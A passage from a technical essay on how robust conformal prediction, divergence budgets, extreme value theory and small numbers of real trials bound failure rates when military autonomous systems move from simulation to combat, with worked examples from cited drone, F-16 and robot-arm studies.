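The engineer finds the β for which g(β) = 1 − α and calibrates at that level, with a small correction for the number of runs. The level depends on f, ε and α but not on the distribution of the scores, so the method remains distribution-free. For total variation distance, g(β) is β − ε, as before. For the χ² version, it is β − √(2εβ(1 − β)), so a 90% target with ε = 0.02 requires calibrating at about 94.5%.

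In the earlier dust example, actual coverage was 74%, but the guaranteed coverage depends on which divergence is known. The total variation distance alone guarantees 50%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.38 alone guarantees 56%, and the χ² divergence of 0.5 alone guarantees 60%. The differences are larger for very small failure probabilities, which the next section covers.

The Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences have a serious drawback for military use because both are infinite if combat includes anything that has zero probability in the simulator. No finite budget in either one allows for a decoy that is missing from the simulator. A budget in total variation distance does, as it did for the loss of GPS.

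### From trajectories to scores

An engineer may find it natural to set a limit on the shift in whole trajectories, such as a vehicle's path over a mission, but the threshold depends only on scores. The data processing inequality implies that if the distributions of trajectories in simulation and combat are within ε of each other, so are the distributions of the scores computed from them.

Total variation distance cannot increase when trajectories are reduced to scores. Every event about the score, such as "the error exceeds 6 metres", is also an event about the trajectory, so the largest gap in probability over score events cannot exceed the largest gap over trajectory events. Other f-divergences cannot increase either, because computing a score averages the likelihood ratios of trajectories that have the same score, and f is convex.

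The inequality makes a trajectory budget safe to use, but the budget may be far larger than the scores require. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, described below, the two sets of flights differ only in the random noise in the recorded height, which has a standard deviation of 3 feet in one set and 3.5 feet in the other. The distance between the distributions is about 0.07 for a single recorded height but rises to about 0.74 for all 106 heights in a flight together, because a long record makes it much easier to tell which noise level produced it. A budget of 0.74 would make even an 80% guarantee empty, but a budget of 0.142 was enough for the scores.

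A budget set directly on the scores avoids this loss but applies only to that score function. If the engineer replaces the prediction model, the scores change and the old budget is no longer justified.

### Small errors in every case, large errors in a few

Total variation distance can reach its maximum of 1 even when every error changes only slightly. Suppose a planner's simulated errors are always a whole number of metres, and each real error is 10 centimetres larger. The two distributions then have no values in common, so the distance between them is 1, although adding 10 centimetres to the threshold would fully restore coverage.

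Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use two limits instead of one. Every score may change by up to a distance r, and a share ε of cases may then change in any way at all. They prove that the worst-case threshold is

(the 1 − α + ε quantile of the simulated scores) + r.

If r is 0, this is the total variation result. Suppose a cheaper position sensor adds up to half a metre to every error, and in up to 5% of encounters the other driver does something the simulator does not model. For a 90% target, the engineer takes the 95th smallest of the 99 simulated errors, say 8 metres, and adds half a metre.

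The distance r suits sensor noise, small calibration errors and slight differences in rendering, which affect nearly every case a little. The share ε suits unmodelled events such as jamming, ambushes and new decoys, which affect a few cases by an unknown amount. Engineers can often measure sensor noise on a test bench, so r has some empirical support that ε lacks. The share ε must still be smaller than α.

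In this example r is in metres of prediction error, the same unit as the score. If r instead limits the change in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, the threshold rises by k × r, where k is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. For a neural network k can be very large. The radar recogniser in the first section had scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.85, so raising the threshold by just 0.15 would put every vehicle type in every prediction set.

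### Where the distributions differ

Total variation distance also does not depend on where in the range of scores two distributions differ. This mattered in the spacecraft experiment by Chenni and colleagues, where a threshold that covered 80% of renderings covered only 10.6% of photographs in harsh light. The total variation distance between the two sets of scores was therefore at least 0.69, and a guarantee that allows for a shift that large can never exceed 31% coverage. Yet the threshold for 95% of renderings covered 96.8% of the same photographs, because the two distributions differed mainly at lower scores.

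Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, make this criticism and propose the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the average distance by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which show the share of scores below each value. If L is the highest density of the calibration scores, then

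loss of coverage ≤ √(2LW).

To derive the bound, suppose coverage at the threshold is c lower in combat than in simulation. Moving left from the threshold, the simulated curve falls by at most L per unit of score and the combat curve cannot rise, so the gap between them shrinks by at most L per unit. The area between the curves is therefore at least that of a triangle with height c and base c/L, which is c²/(2L). This area cannot exceed W, so c is at most √(2LW).

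The square root makes the bound weak for small shifts. Suppose no more than 20% of the planner's errors fall within any one-metre range, so L is 0.2 per metre. If W is 10 centimetres, the bound allows a loss of 20 percentage points. Adding 10 centimetres to every error would cause a loss of at most 2 points. The bound is larger because the same average movement could instead come from shifting only the errors less than a metre below the threshold, moving each just past it. To limit the loss to one point, W could be at most a quarter of a millimetre.

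Xu and colleagues mainly use the distance to train better models. They split it into parts due to covariate shift and concept shift, reduce the first by reweighting, and reduce the second with a training penalty. On six datasets, including traffic and epidemic forecasts, actual coverage was within 3.2 percentage points of the target on average, for targets from 10% to 90%. The prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method.

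The test data in these experiments were an unknown mixture of the sources used in training. A military version would need labelled data from several sources, perhaps different simulators and test ranges, and combat would have to resemble some mixture of them. An average error of 3.2 percentage points may be acceptable for a 90% target, but it is more than three times the 1% failure rate that a 99% target permits.

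### A chosen class of shifts

Engineers can also limit the kind of shift instead of its size. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) lets them list possibly overlapping features of the input and the true answer, such as "dusk", "forest" or "T-72". The method fits a threshold that varies with these features. Coverage is then close to 1 − α for every Q whose likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the features, even if the engineers don't know the weights.

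The earlier example of five terrains, four kinds of weather, three seasons, and targets with or without netting had 120 groups but needs only 14 such features. However, the guarantee covers fewer shifts. If terrain and weather both change and are independent, the likelihood ratio is a product of two factors, which is generally not a weighted sum of the 14 features. To cover this shift, the engineer would have to add features for combinations of terrain and weather.

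The error in coverage grows in proportion to the largest likelihood ratio. With 10,000 runs, a largest ratio of 3, a 90% target and 95% confidence, one term of the bound by Bairaktari and colleagues is 8 percentage points. Another term contains an unspecified constant. Like reweighting, the method cannot cover events that the simulator never produces.

### Monitoring a flight in progress

Zhao and colleagues apply a shift budget to runtime verification, which checks during a run whether the system will meet its requirement. Their main example is a simulated F-16 that must stay at or above 60 feet from time 0 to time 105. At time 100, a neural network predicts the last five heights, and the monitor computes the predicted robustness, here the smallest margin above 60 feet. The score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, so it is high when the prediction was too optimistic.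 Subtracting the threshold from a new prediction gives a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the monitor can report that, with the chosen probability, the flight will meet the requirement.

The target was 80%, with 2,000 calibration flights and a budget of 0.142. The robust threshold was therefore the 1,885th smallest score, compared with the 1,601st without a budget. The team repeated the test 50 times with 100 new flights each time, and only the robust threshold reached the target.

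These flights give little information about real aircraft because they are all copies of a single simulated trajectory with random noise added, slightly more for "deployment" than for calibration.

The team also built a monitor that shows which part of a requirement is at risk. It computes a separate bound for every condition at every future time, using the largest normalised error in each run as the score. An earlier version divided the permitted failure probability of 0.2 among the time steps. Each of the five steps in the F-16 example would have had α = 0.04, which is less than the shift budget of 0.142, so the guarantee would have been empty. With a single score per run, the whole 0.2 is available. The more detailed monitor's bounds were so conservative that it reached 80% coverage even without a shift budget.

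Another test used a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector. Only the range of the box's starting positions changed, moving by one centimetre in each of two directions. About a tenth of the new positions lay outside the old range, so the Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences between the two distributions of starting positions were infinite, while the total variation distance was about 0.10.

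### A drone swarm

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups of drones. In the simulator, drones fly past 14 obstacles with a reference speed of 6 for calibration and 5.9 for deployment. At time 50, the monitor predicts whether one drone will avoid the ground and the obstacles until time 120 and reach its goal. In some tests, the drone must also stay in contact with an observer on the ground, directly or through other drones.

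For a single drone in a swarm of five, the target coverage was 80% and the shift budget was 0.172. With 500 calibration runs, this budget raises the threshold from the 401st to the 487th smallest score. Average coverage with the higher threshold was above 80%. When the requirement included communication, the budgets were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for swarms of five, seven and ten drones. With five drones, coverage under the ordinary threshold fell short of 80%.

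A speed difference of less than 2% therefore used up most of the permitted failure probability in the single-drone test. If the target had been 90% instead of 80%, the guarantee would have been empty in every swarm test except the one with seven drones. The paper's introduction mentions hostile drones as a possible cause of shift, but the experiments changed only the speed.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three prediction models on the five-drone task, with a target of 70% and a budget of 0.217, so they calibrated at 91.7%. In one test of 100 flights, coverage was 69% with a convolutional network, 78% with a recurrent network and 87% with a transformer. The 69% is within sampling error of the target. The small change in speed lowered the convolutional network's coverage by about 23 percentage points, roughly the entire budget, and the transformer's by about 5. The transformer had the least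 accurate predictions and the most pessimistic lower bounds. The loss in practice can therefore come close to the theoretical worst case, and it depends heavily on the model.

### A planner that generates its own calibration data

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) first try to reduce the shift, because allowing for a large one makes a planner overcautious. Their planner measures a feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions. The planner calibrates on these errors and adds a margin for the remaining difference between synthetic and real errors.

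In the test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor. The researchers created ten environments in which the other vehicles moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data and headed for different points across the corridor. They trained the generative model on five of these and kept five unseen. The planner recognised its environment from the other vehicles' average sideways speed. The target was 90%, and the researchers compared four ways of setting the threshold:

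- With fixed calibration data from the original environment, collisions were frequent when the vehicle planned its route only once, at the start.
- With synthetic data but no margin, some collisions still happened.
- With synthetic data and a margin estimated from test data, coverage reached 90% in all ten environments and there were almost no collisions.
- With synthetic data and a margin calculated from the generative model's error on held-out data, the results were similarly good.

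Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the prediction sets are valid.

The margin corresponds to r in the Lévy–Prokhorov method, with ε set to zero. It covers the case where every error is somewhat larger than expected, but not the case where a few vehicles behave in a completely new way. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the case where other vehicles react to the planner, as an enemy driver would.

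Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step. With the generation of 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors included, each step still took less than half a second. The simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might need a faster generator.

### Whether the budget is a guess

In all these monitoring and planning experiments, "deployment" was a second simulation, and the researchers used data from it to set the budget or margin.

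| Experiment | What changed in "deployment" | Target | Budget or margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | Noise of 3.5 feet instead of 3 | 80% | 0.142 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | Speed of 5.9 instead of 6 | 80% | 0.172 |
| Swarms with communication | Speed of 5.9 instead of 6 | 80% | 0.077 to 0.145 |
| Comparison of prediction models | Speed of 5.9 instead of 6 | 70% | 0.217 |
| Planner with synthetic data | Other vehicles' speeds and goals | 90% | Set separately for each environment |

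For the swarm, the team estimated the budget from the same 500 deployment flights from which it drew the test flights. The experiments therefore confirm that the thresholds work when the budget is about right, but they provide no evidence that an engineer could choose it correctly before deployment.

An obvious objection is that the guarantee is only as good as ε, and ε is a guess. The researchers largely accept the premise. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the budget a long-standing problem and describe their own way of estimating it as heuristic. Rahaman and colleagues write that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. Their answer, which Zhao and colleagues share, is that engineers can treat the budget as a design margin, as they do in robust control. An engineer who designs an autopilot this way requires it to keep the aircraft stable at every weight within,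 say, 10% of the expected one, and so does not need to know the exact weight.

The comparison is only partly fair, because engineers can weigh aircraft and learn how much their weights vary, but nobody can measure beforehand what share of combat missions will differ from simulated ones. Real trials can provide an estimate for the conditions of the trial, as a later section explains.

A safety board can ask how large a shift the system could tolerate instead of choosing a budget. Suppose the board accepts a failure probability of 5%, and 999 simulated missions without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability in simulation, with 95% confidence. The system then meets the limit if no more than 4.7% of combat missions differ from simulated ones, even if it fails in every mission that differs. Officers who know the likely opponent can debate whether jamming, new decoys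 and unfamiliar tactics would affect more than about one mission in twenty.

Existing measurements can also show that a proposed budget is too small, because the total variation distance is at least as large as the change in any event's probability. The French radar recogniser was correct on 93.6% of simulated test images and 87% of real ones, so the distance between the two sets is at least 0.066, apart from sampling error. An engineer who calibrated on those simulated images could not use total variation distance to guarantee 95% coverage on the real ones, even with unlimited simulated images.

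## Why bounds on rare failures loosen fastest

A safety board that accepts a failure probability of 5% can tolerate a shift budget of 0.01, which might raise its bound from 4% to 5%. For a failure that occurs in one simulated mission in a million, the same budget raises the bound ten-thousandfold, to about 1%. Let p be the failure probability in simulation and q the failure probability in combat. When p is very small, the bound on q depends mostly on how the engineer measures the difference between simulation and combat.

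### Four limits on the same probability

If the total variation distance is at most ε, then q ≤ p + ε, as before.

An engineer might instead cap the likelihood ratio by assuming that no kind of mission is more than Γ times as common in combat as in simulation. Failed missions are then also at most Γ times as common in combat, so q ≤ Γp.

The χ² divergence, here the average of (w − 1)² over P without the earlier factor of ½, penalises large likelihood ratios w heavily. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of w ln w, penalises them less. In the worst case for either one, every failure becomes more common by the same factor, q/p, and every success rarer by the same factor, (1 − q)/(1 − p). For a χ² divergence of at most ρ, this gives

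(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ ρ, and therefore q ≤ p + √(ρp(1 − p)).

For a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most κ, q is at most the largest number for which

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ.

This has no simple solution but is easy to solve numerically, as Blanchet and Murthy point out in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* (2016), which uses the same two-outcome calculation. The table shows the largest possible q for four values of p.

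| p in simulation | Total variation 0.01 | Kullback–Leibler 0.1 | χ² 0.1 | Ratio capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 26% | 19% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1% |
| One in a million | 1.0001% | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| One in a billion | 1% | 0.7% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

Total variation distance gives the tightest bound when p = 10%, where the cap on the ratio gives no useful bound. When p is one in a million, the bound from the cap is a thousand times tighter than the one from total variation.

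The budgets in the table describe shifts of different sizes, so comparing the measures on a single shift is fairer. In the earlier dusk example, the total variation distance is 0.4, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.38, the χ² divergence is 1 and the largest ratio is 3. If p is one in a million, these values limit q to 40%, 4%, 0.1% and three in a million respectively. The last limit is the true maximum, which q reaches if every failure happens at dusk.

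The choice of measure also determines how much simulation a board must require. Suppose the board wants q to be at most one in 100,000. With the ratio capped at 10, p must be at most one in a million, which takes about three million failure-free runs to show at 95% confidence. With a χ² divergence of 0.1, p must be at most about one in a billion, which takes about three billion runs. With a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1, p must have more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point. With a total variation distance of 0.01, no p is small enough.

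### One inequality behind three of the bounds

The combat failure probability q is the average of w over simulated cases, counting successes as zero. This assumes that every combat failure has some chance of occurring in simulation. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then gives for any a above 1

q ≤ (E_P[wᵃ])^(1/a) × p^(1 − 1/a),

where E_P is the average over P. The exponent of p determines how much a better simulated result helps. With a = 2 it is one half, so p has to fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold. This is the χ² case, because E_P[w²] = 1 + ρ, although the exact formula above is about three times tighter in the one-in-a-million example. As a grows, the first factor approaches the largest ratio and the exponent approaches 1, which gives q ≤ Γp. As a falls towards 1, the exponent falls to zero and the bound becomes useless.

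The Rényi divergence of order a is R = ln(E_P[wᵃ])/(a − 1), so the same inequality is

q ≤ (p × e^R)^(1 − 1/a).

As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence generally approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is why a Kullback–Leibler budget constrains rare failures so weakly. Its bound on q shrinks only logarithmically as p falls. Even at p = one in a trillion, a budget of 0.1 allows q to be about 0.5%.

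Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that the Kullback–Leibler divergence limits only the average of ln w over combat cases, which a few cases with enormous ratios barely change. Bounding rare failures also requires control of the higher moments, which Rényi divergences provide. In their comparisons, the Kullback–Leibler bound was tighter for common events and the Rényi bounds for sufficiently rare ones. Computing both takes little effort, so they suggest using whichever is smaller.

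One of their examples can be adapted to show that a modest shift can make rare failures much more common, so the bounds are not merely pessimistic. Suppose a planner's prediction errors follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 metre in simulation and 1.25 metres in combat. Errors above 2.3 metres have a probability of 10% in simulation and are 1.6 times as common in combat. Errors above 13.8 metres have a probability of one in a million in simulation and are 16 times as common in combat. Errors above 20.7 metres have a probability of one in a billion in simulation and are 63 times as common in combat. The rarer the failure, the more the shift multiplies its probability, and no cap Γ holds for all failures.

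For the 13.8-metre failure, the true combat probability is 1.6 in 100,000. The upper bound is 8,000 in 100,000 using total variation distance, 400 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 30 using the χ² divergence. Hölder's inequality with the best order, about 4.7, lowers it to 2.8. But to calculate that bound, the engineer would need to know the average of w to the power 4.7, which depends mainly on the largest and rarest errors. For powers of 5 and above, the average is infinite.

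### How much a wider margin helps

If the bound on q is too high, an engineer might try to lower it by designing the system to tolerate larger errors, so that p becomes tiny. How much this lowers the bound depends on how the worst-case probability falls as the margin grows. This is a question for extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose the simulated errors have a power-law tail in which doubling the margin divides p by 16. Blanchet and Murthy prove that with a Rényi budget of order a, the worst case still follows a power law, but with the exponent multiplied by 1 − 1/a. For order 2, doubling the margin therefore divides the worst-case q by only 4. A smaller budget lowers the worst-case q at every margin but doesn't change this exponent.

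With a Kullback–Leibler budget, the worst case falls roughly as one over the logarithm of the margin. Raising the margin from 100 to 200 times the typical error reduces it by about 13%. If the simulated errors instead have a light tail, as exponential errors do, doubling a large margin still only roughly halves the worst case, however small the Kullback–Leibler budget. For the same errors with a Rényi budget of order above 1, the worst case falls faster than any power of the margin.

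*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) traces these results to how fast the function f in the divergence grows for large ratios. If f grows only in proportion to the ratio, the worst-case probability levels off at a positive constant. One such measure, triangle discrimination, averages (w − 1)²/(w + 1). With a budget of 0.1, its worst case never drops below 9.5%, whatever the margin. Total variation distance behaves the same way, with ε as the constant.

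Bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases move, have the same problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) studies normally distributed inputs and a failure region at distance r from their centre. The nominal failure probability falls exponentially as r grows, but the worst-case probability falls no faster than d²/r², where d is the permitted root-mean-square movement. This is because moving a share d²/r² of the cases by a distance r gives a root-mean-square movement of exactly d.

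Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed quantity is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of one in a million. If every case moves up by a tenth of a standard deviation, the probability of failure rises to about 1.6 in a million. If the same total movement is used only to push the nearest cases over the limit, the formula used by Ahn and colleagues gives a probability of about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. A budget that limits only the total movement allows both shifts.

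Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, finds similar inflation for the average of the worst losses and proposes a remedy. The remedy fits the reference model's tail to data and uses a divergence that grows faster than any power of the likelihood ratio, which excludes every distribution with a heavier tail than the reference model. The worst case then grows at about the same rate as the true risk. This is sensible for an insurer, whose past claims come from roughly the same distribution as future ones. But an engineer who fits the reference tail to simulated errors would be assuming that combat errors have no heavier a tail than simulated ones, which is uncertain.

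With real data, the loosening can be moderate. Blanchet and Murthy fitted an extreme-value model to 48 years of annual maximum rainfall at a site in south-west England. The model put the daily rainfall exceeded about once a century at 98.6 millimetres. Allowing the true distribution to differ from the model by a Rényi divergence of up to 0.05, at order 2, raised this to about 132 millimetres. They estimated the 0.05 by comparing the model with the rainfall records, but no such records exist for a future war.

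### Failures that are missing from the simulator

Capping the likelihood ratio w gives by far the best bound for rare failures, but even a generous cap, such as 10 or 100, has to hold for the failures. The ratio q/p is the average of w among simulated failures, and a team whose three million runs all succeeded has no failures to examine. The team may know a great deal about how often fog or dusk occurs in combat and still know nothing about w for the missions that fail.

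If the simulator cannot produce even one type of failure, Γ is infinite, and so are the χ², Kullback–Leibler and Rényi divergences. Replacing the cap with one of these divergences therefore does not help.

Γ can be infinite even when nothing is missing, as with the exponential errors above. Birrell and colleagues consider a cap untenable in many applications for this reason. Their main example is a model fitted to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. They wanted to test what would happen if the probability of very early failure declined more slowly towards zero than the model predicts. The likelihood ratio then grows without limit as the lifetime approaches zero, so capping it would rule out this scenario.

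A compromise is to apply the cap to most missions and leave a share ε unrestricted:

q ≤ (1 − ε)Γp + ε.

With Γ = 10, p = one in a million and ε = one in 10,000, the bound is 1.1 in 10,000. About nine-tenths of it comes from the unrestricted missions, and further simulation can reduce only the other tenth. Engineers can lower ε by finding and adding a failure type that the simulator lacks, such as a new form of jamming. That raises p if the system handles the jamming badly, but they can measure and reduce p.

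### Extrapolating beyond the largest simulated score

Even p is hard to bound when it is very small, because n runs cannot support a marginal bound below 1/(n+1). *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) goes below this limit by making an assumption about the shape of the tail and replacing the usual threshold with an extrapolated one.

1. Choose a high cut-off u, such as the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, and keep the scores above it.
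2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed u. Under mild conditions, the tail of almost any common distribution approaches this form. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
3. Calculate the score that a new case should exceed with probability α: u + (σ/ξ) × ((0.05/α)^ξ − 1).
4. To allow for error in the fit, use the upper end of a confidence interval for such a score as the threshold.

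For the last step, the engineer can split α in half. One half allows for the chance that the interval misses the true value, and the other for the chance that the new score exceeds that value. If the interval is as reliable as stated, coverage is at least 1 − α.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 simulated encounters and wants α = 0.0001, for which the ordinary threshold is infinite. If 50 prediction errors exceed 8 metres, with σ = 1 metre and ξ = 0.1, step 3 gives a threshold of 16.6 metres. The threshold would be 14.2 metres with ξ = 0 and 26.2 metres with ξ = 0.3. Fifty errors are too few to distinguish these values of ξ reliably, since the standard error of ξ is about 0.16. Pasche and colleagues therefore do not rely on step 3 alone.

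They tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and values of α from 0.001 down to 0.00001. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite intervals in most of these settings. With heavy-tailed data, the simple extrapolation in step 3 often gave too little coverage. The most cautious type of confidence interval, based on the profile likelihood, reached the target coverage on average in nearly every setting and fell slightly short in one with α = 0.00001. It was often wider than necessary at the larger values of α. The calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions with 1,000 cases and the smallest α, but in none with 10,000 cases.

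The team also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, calibrating on ten years of data and testing on the following 38. At the 99.99% level, the flow should exceed a correct method's intervals about 1.4 times in 38 years, and it exceeded the extrapolated intervals at most once with each forecasting model. This is weak evidence, because a method with twice the permitted error rate would have about a 23% chance of doing equally well. The evidence is stronger at less extreme levels, where more exceedances are expected.

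Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that they give up the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that this is unavoidable, since any guarantee about a region without data needs additional assumptions. Pasche and colleagues assume that the tail continues smoothly. This assumption suits errors that grow gradually, such as a planner's error in metres, better than failures with a separate cause.

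Blanchet and Murthy show that a standard extreme-value method can greatly underestimate rare values when the tail is not smooth. They drew 2,000 values from a distribution with no values between 5 and 55, and used the method to estimate the value exceeded once in 1,000 draws. About a sixth of the draws should lie above the gap, yet for most ways of grouping the data, the 95% confidence interval was far below the true value. A tracker would produce errors like these if it were accurate to within 5 metres except when it confused two vehicles, and then wrong by more than 55 metres.

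A more basic limitation of extreme conformal prediction for military use is that it extrapolates the tail of the simulated errors. Engelke and colleagues likewise treat the extreme cases in their review as draws from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose one real driver in 1,000 reacts to gunfire in a way that the simulator does not model, and the planner's prediction is then wrong by 40 metres. The simulated errors include no such cases, so the 16.6-metre threshold, meant to fail once in 10,000 encounters, fails at least ten times as often.

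The Aare data also had a distribution shift. Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. They adjusted for the seasons by giving more weight in the tail fit to calibration days from the same time of year. An engineer could weight simulated encounters by light or weather in the same way.

Extrapolation also does little to tighten the bound when the allowance for shift is much larger than p. With 999 failure-free missions and a total variation budget of 0.01, p is 0.1% and the marginal bound on combat failures is 1.1%. If a tail model justified lowering p to one in a million, the bound would fall only to 1.0001%.

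## Using a limited number of real trials

In most of these bounds, the largest term is an allowance for the shift between simulation and reality, and the engineer has to assume its size. Real trials can replace part of that assumption with evidence, but armies can stage few of them. Counting failures in those trials is far easier than measuring how far the simulator is from reality.

### The cost of measuring the gap

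Suppose a team has unlimited simulated scores for a planner and wants to know how far their distribution is from that of the real scores. For continuous scores, no number of real trials can give a useful upper bound on the total variation distance without further assumptions. For example, the real scores might take only a billion values, spread out just like the simulated scores. The distance would then be 1, but a few thousand trials would look the same as if it were 0.

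A weaker measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves of scores. It is sufficient for coverage, because coverage is the share of scores at or below the threshold. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the curve measured in n real trials differs from the true one by more than ε at some point with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives

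n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 trials.

These trials measure the distance only to within 0.01. Even with a perfect simulator, the measured distance would typically be about 0.006 by chance, so the team could claim only that the distance is at most 0.016. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would take about 50,000 trials.

By contrast, 299 real trials without a failure show directly that the failure probability is below 1%. The team that measured the gap would have a weaker bound after 18,400 trials, because it has to add at least 0.01 to the simulated failure probability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the corresponding bounds for smaller tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that measuring an ordinary success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials.

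| Claim, with 95% confidence | Real trials needed |
|---|---|
| Failure probability at most 13.9% | 20, with no failures |
| Failure probability at most 5.8% | 50, with no failures |
| Success rate known to within 10 points | About 100 |
| Failure probability at most 1% | 299 with no failures, or 473 with one |
| Score distribution known to within 0.01 | About 18,400 |

A system needs a failure probability well below 1% to have a good chance of passing the 299-trial test. With a true failure probability of 0.5% it passes 22% of the time, and with 0.1% it passes 74% of the time.

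### Why more simulation does not replace real trials

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed only if the team knows something that links simulated results to real ones. Without that knowledge, the simulator could produce the same output whether the real system never fails or fails in 1% of missions. Ruling out the 1% failure rate with 95% confidence then takes 299 real trials without a failure, however many simulated missions the team has run.

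*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without assuming any such link. For each candidate value of the true failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that value before each real trial. The method rules out a candidate once the gambler's wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is correct, the bets gain nothing on average, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

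The simulators determine only the direction and size of the bets, and those that predicted earlier trials well get more weight. A bad simulator therefore makes the interval wider but not invalid. The team can stop testing whenever the interval is narrow enough. In experiments on artificial data and real robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower than those from other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

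If a system never fails in testing, even the best betting strategy needs at least as many trials as the ordinary calculation. When the candidate failure rate is 1%, betting everything on success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/0.99 with each successful trial, so the wealth first reaches 20 after 299 trials.

### Running the same scenarios twice

An average success rate measured in simulation can be badly wrong. *CoRMA* (2026) reports that FORGE, an earlier method for robotic assembly, almost always succeeded at meshing gears and inserting pegs in simulation. On a real robot, it succeeded 25.0% of the time at meshing gears and 12.5% of the time at inserting pegs.

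Prediction-powered inference corrects such averages using a small number of real trials. It was designed for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a model labels the rest. Applying it to an uncrewed ground vehicle takes five steps.

1. Draw a large number of scenarios at random from the conditions of interest.
2. Recreate each scenario in the simulator and run the vehicle's software there.
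3. Pick some of the scenarios at random and run them with the real vehicle too.
4. For these pairs, average the real result minus the simulated one. This average is called the rectifier.
5. Add the rectifier to the average of the remaining simulated results.

Suppose the team runs 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in reality** | 12 | 8 |
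| **Succeeds in reality** | 3 | 77 |

The vehicle fails in 20% of the real missions and 15% of their simulated copies, so the rectifier is 5 percentage points. If it fails in 17% of 10,000 other simulated missions, adding the rectifier gives a corrected estimate of 22%. This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, because the simulator's error enters the rectifier with the opposite sign and cancels out.

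The real missions alone give 20%, plus or minus 7.8 points. The corrected estimate narrows the margin of error to 6.5 points, which would take about 147 real missions without simulation. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 11 pairs that disagree, so further simulation would hardly reduce it.

### Savings in robot experiments

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

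The first control program had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato, and the team tested how well it handled other objects. Each paired trial used one object, with the score averaged over five starting positions. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Simulation saved over 25% of the real trials, because reaching the same width without it would have taken about 80 objects instead of 60.

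The second program, a general-purpose robot model called π0, was trained further on seven objects. With 60 pairs and about 2,100 extra simulations, the saving was just over 20%, but it disappeared when the team left out the hardest of the four starting positions.

| Test | Average real score | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
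|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The savings depend on the variance of the difference between paired scores. If Y is the real score, f the simulated one and ρ their correlation, this variance is

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ × √(Var(Y) × Var(f)).

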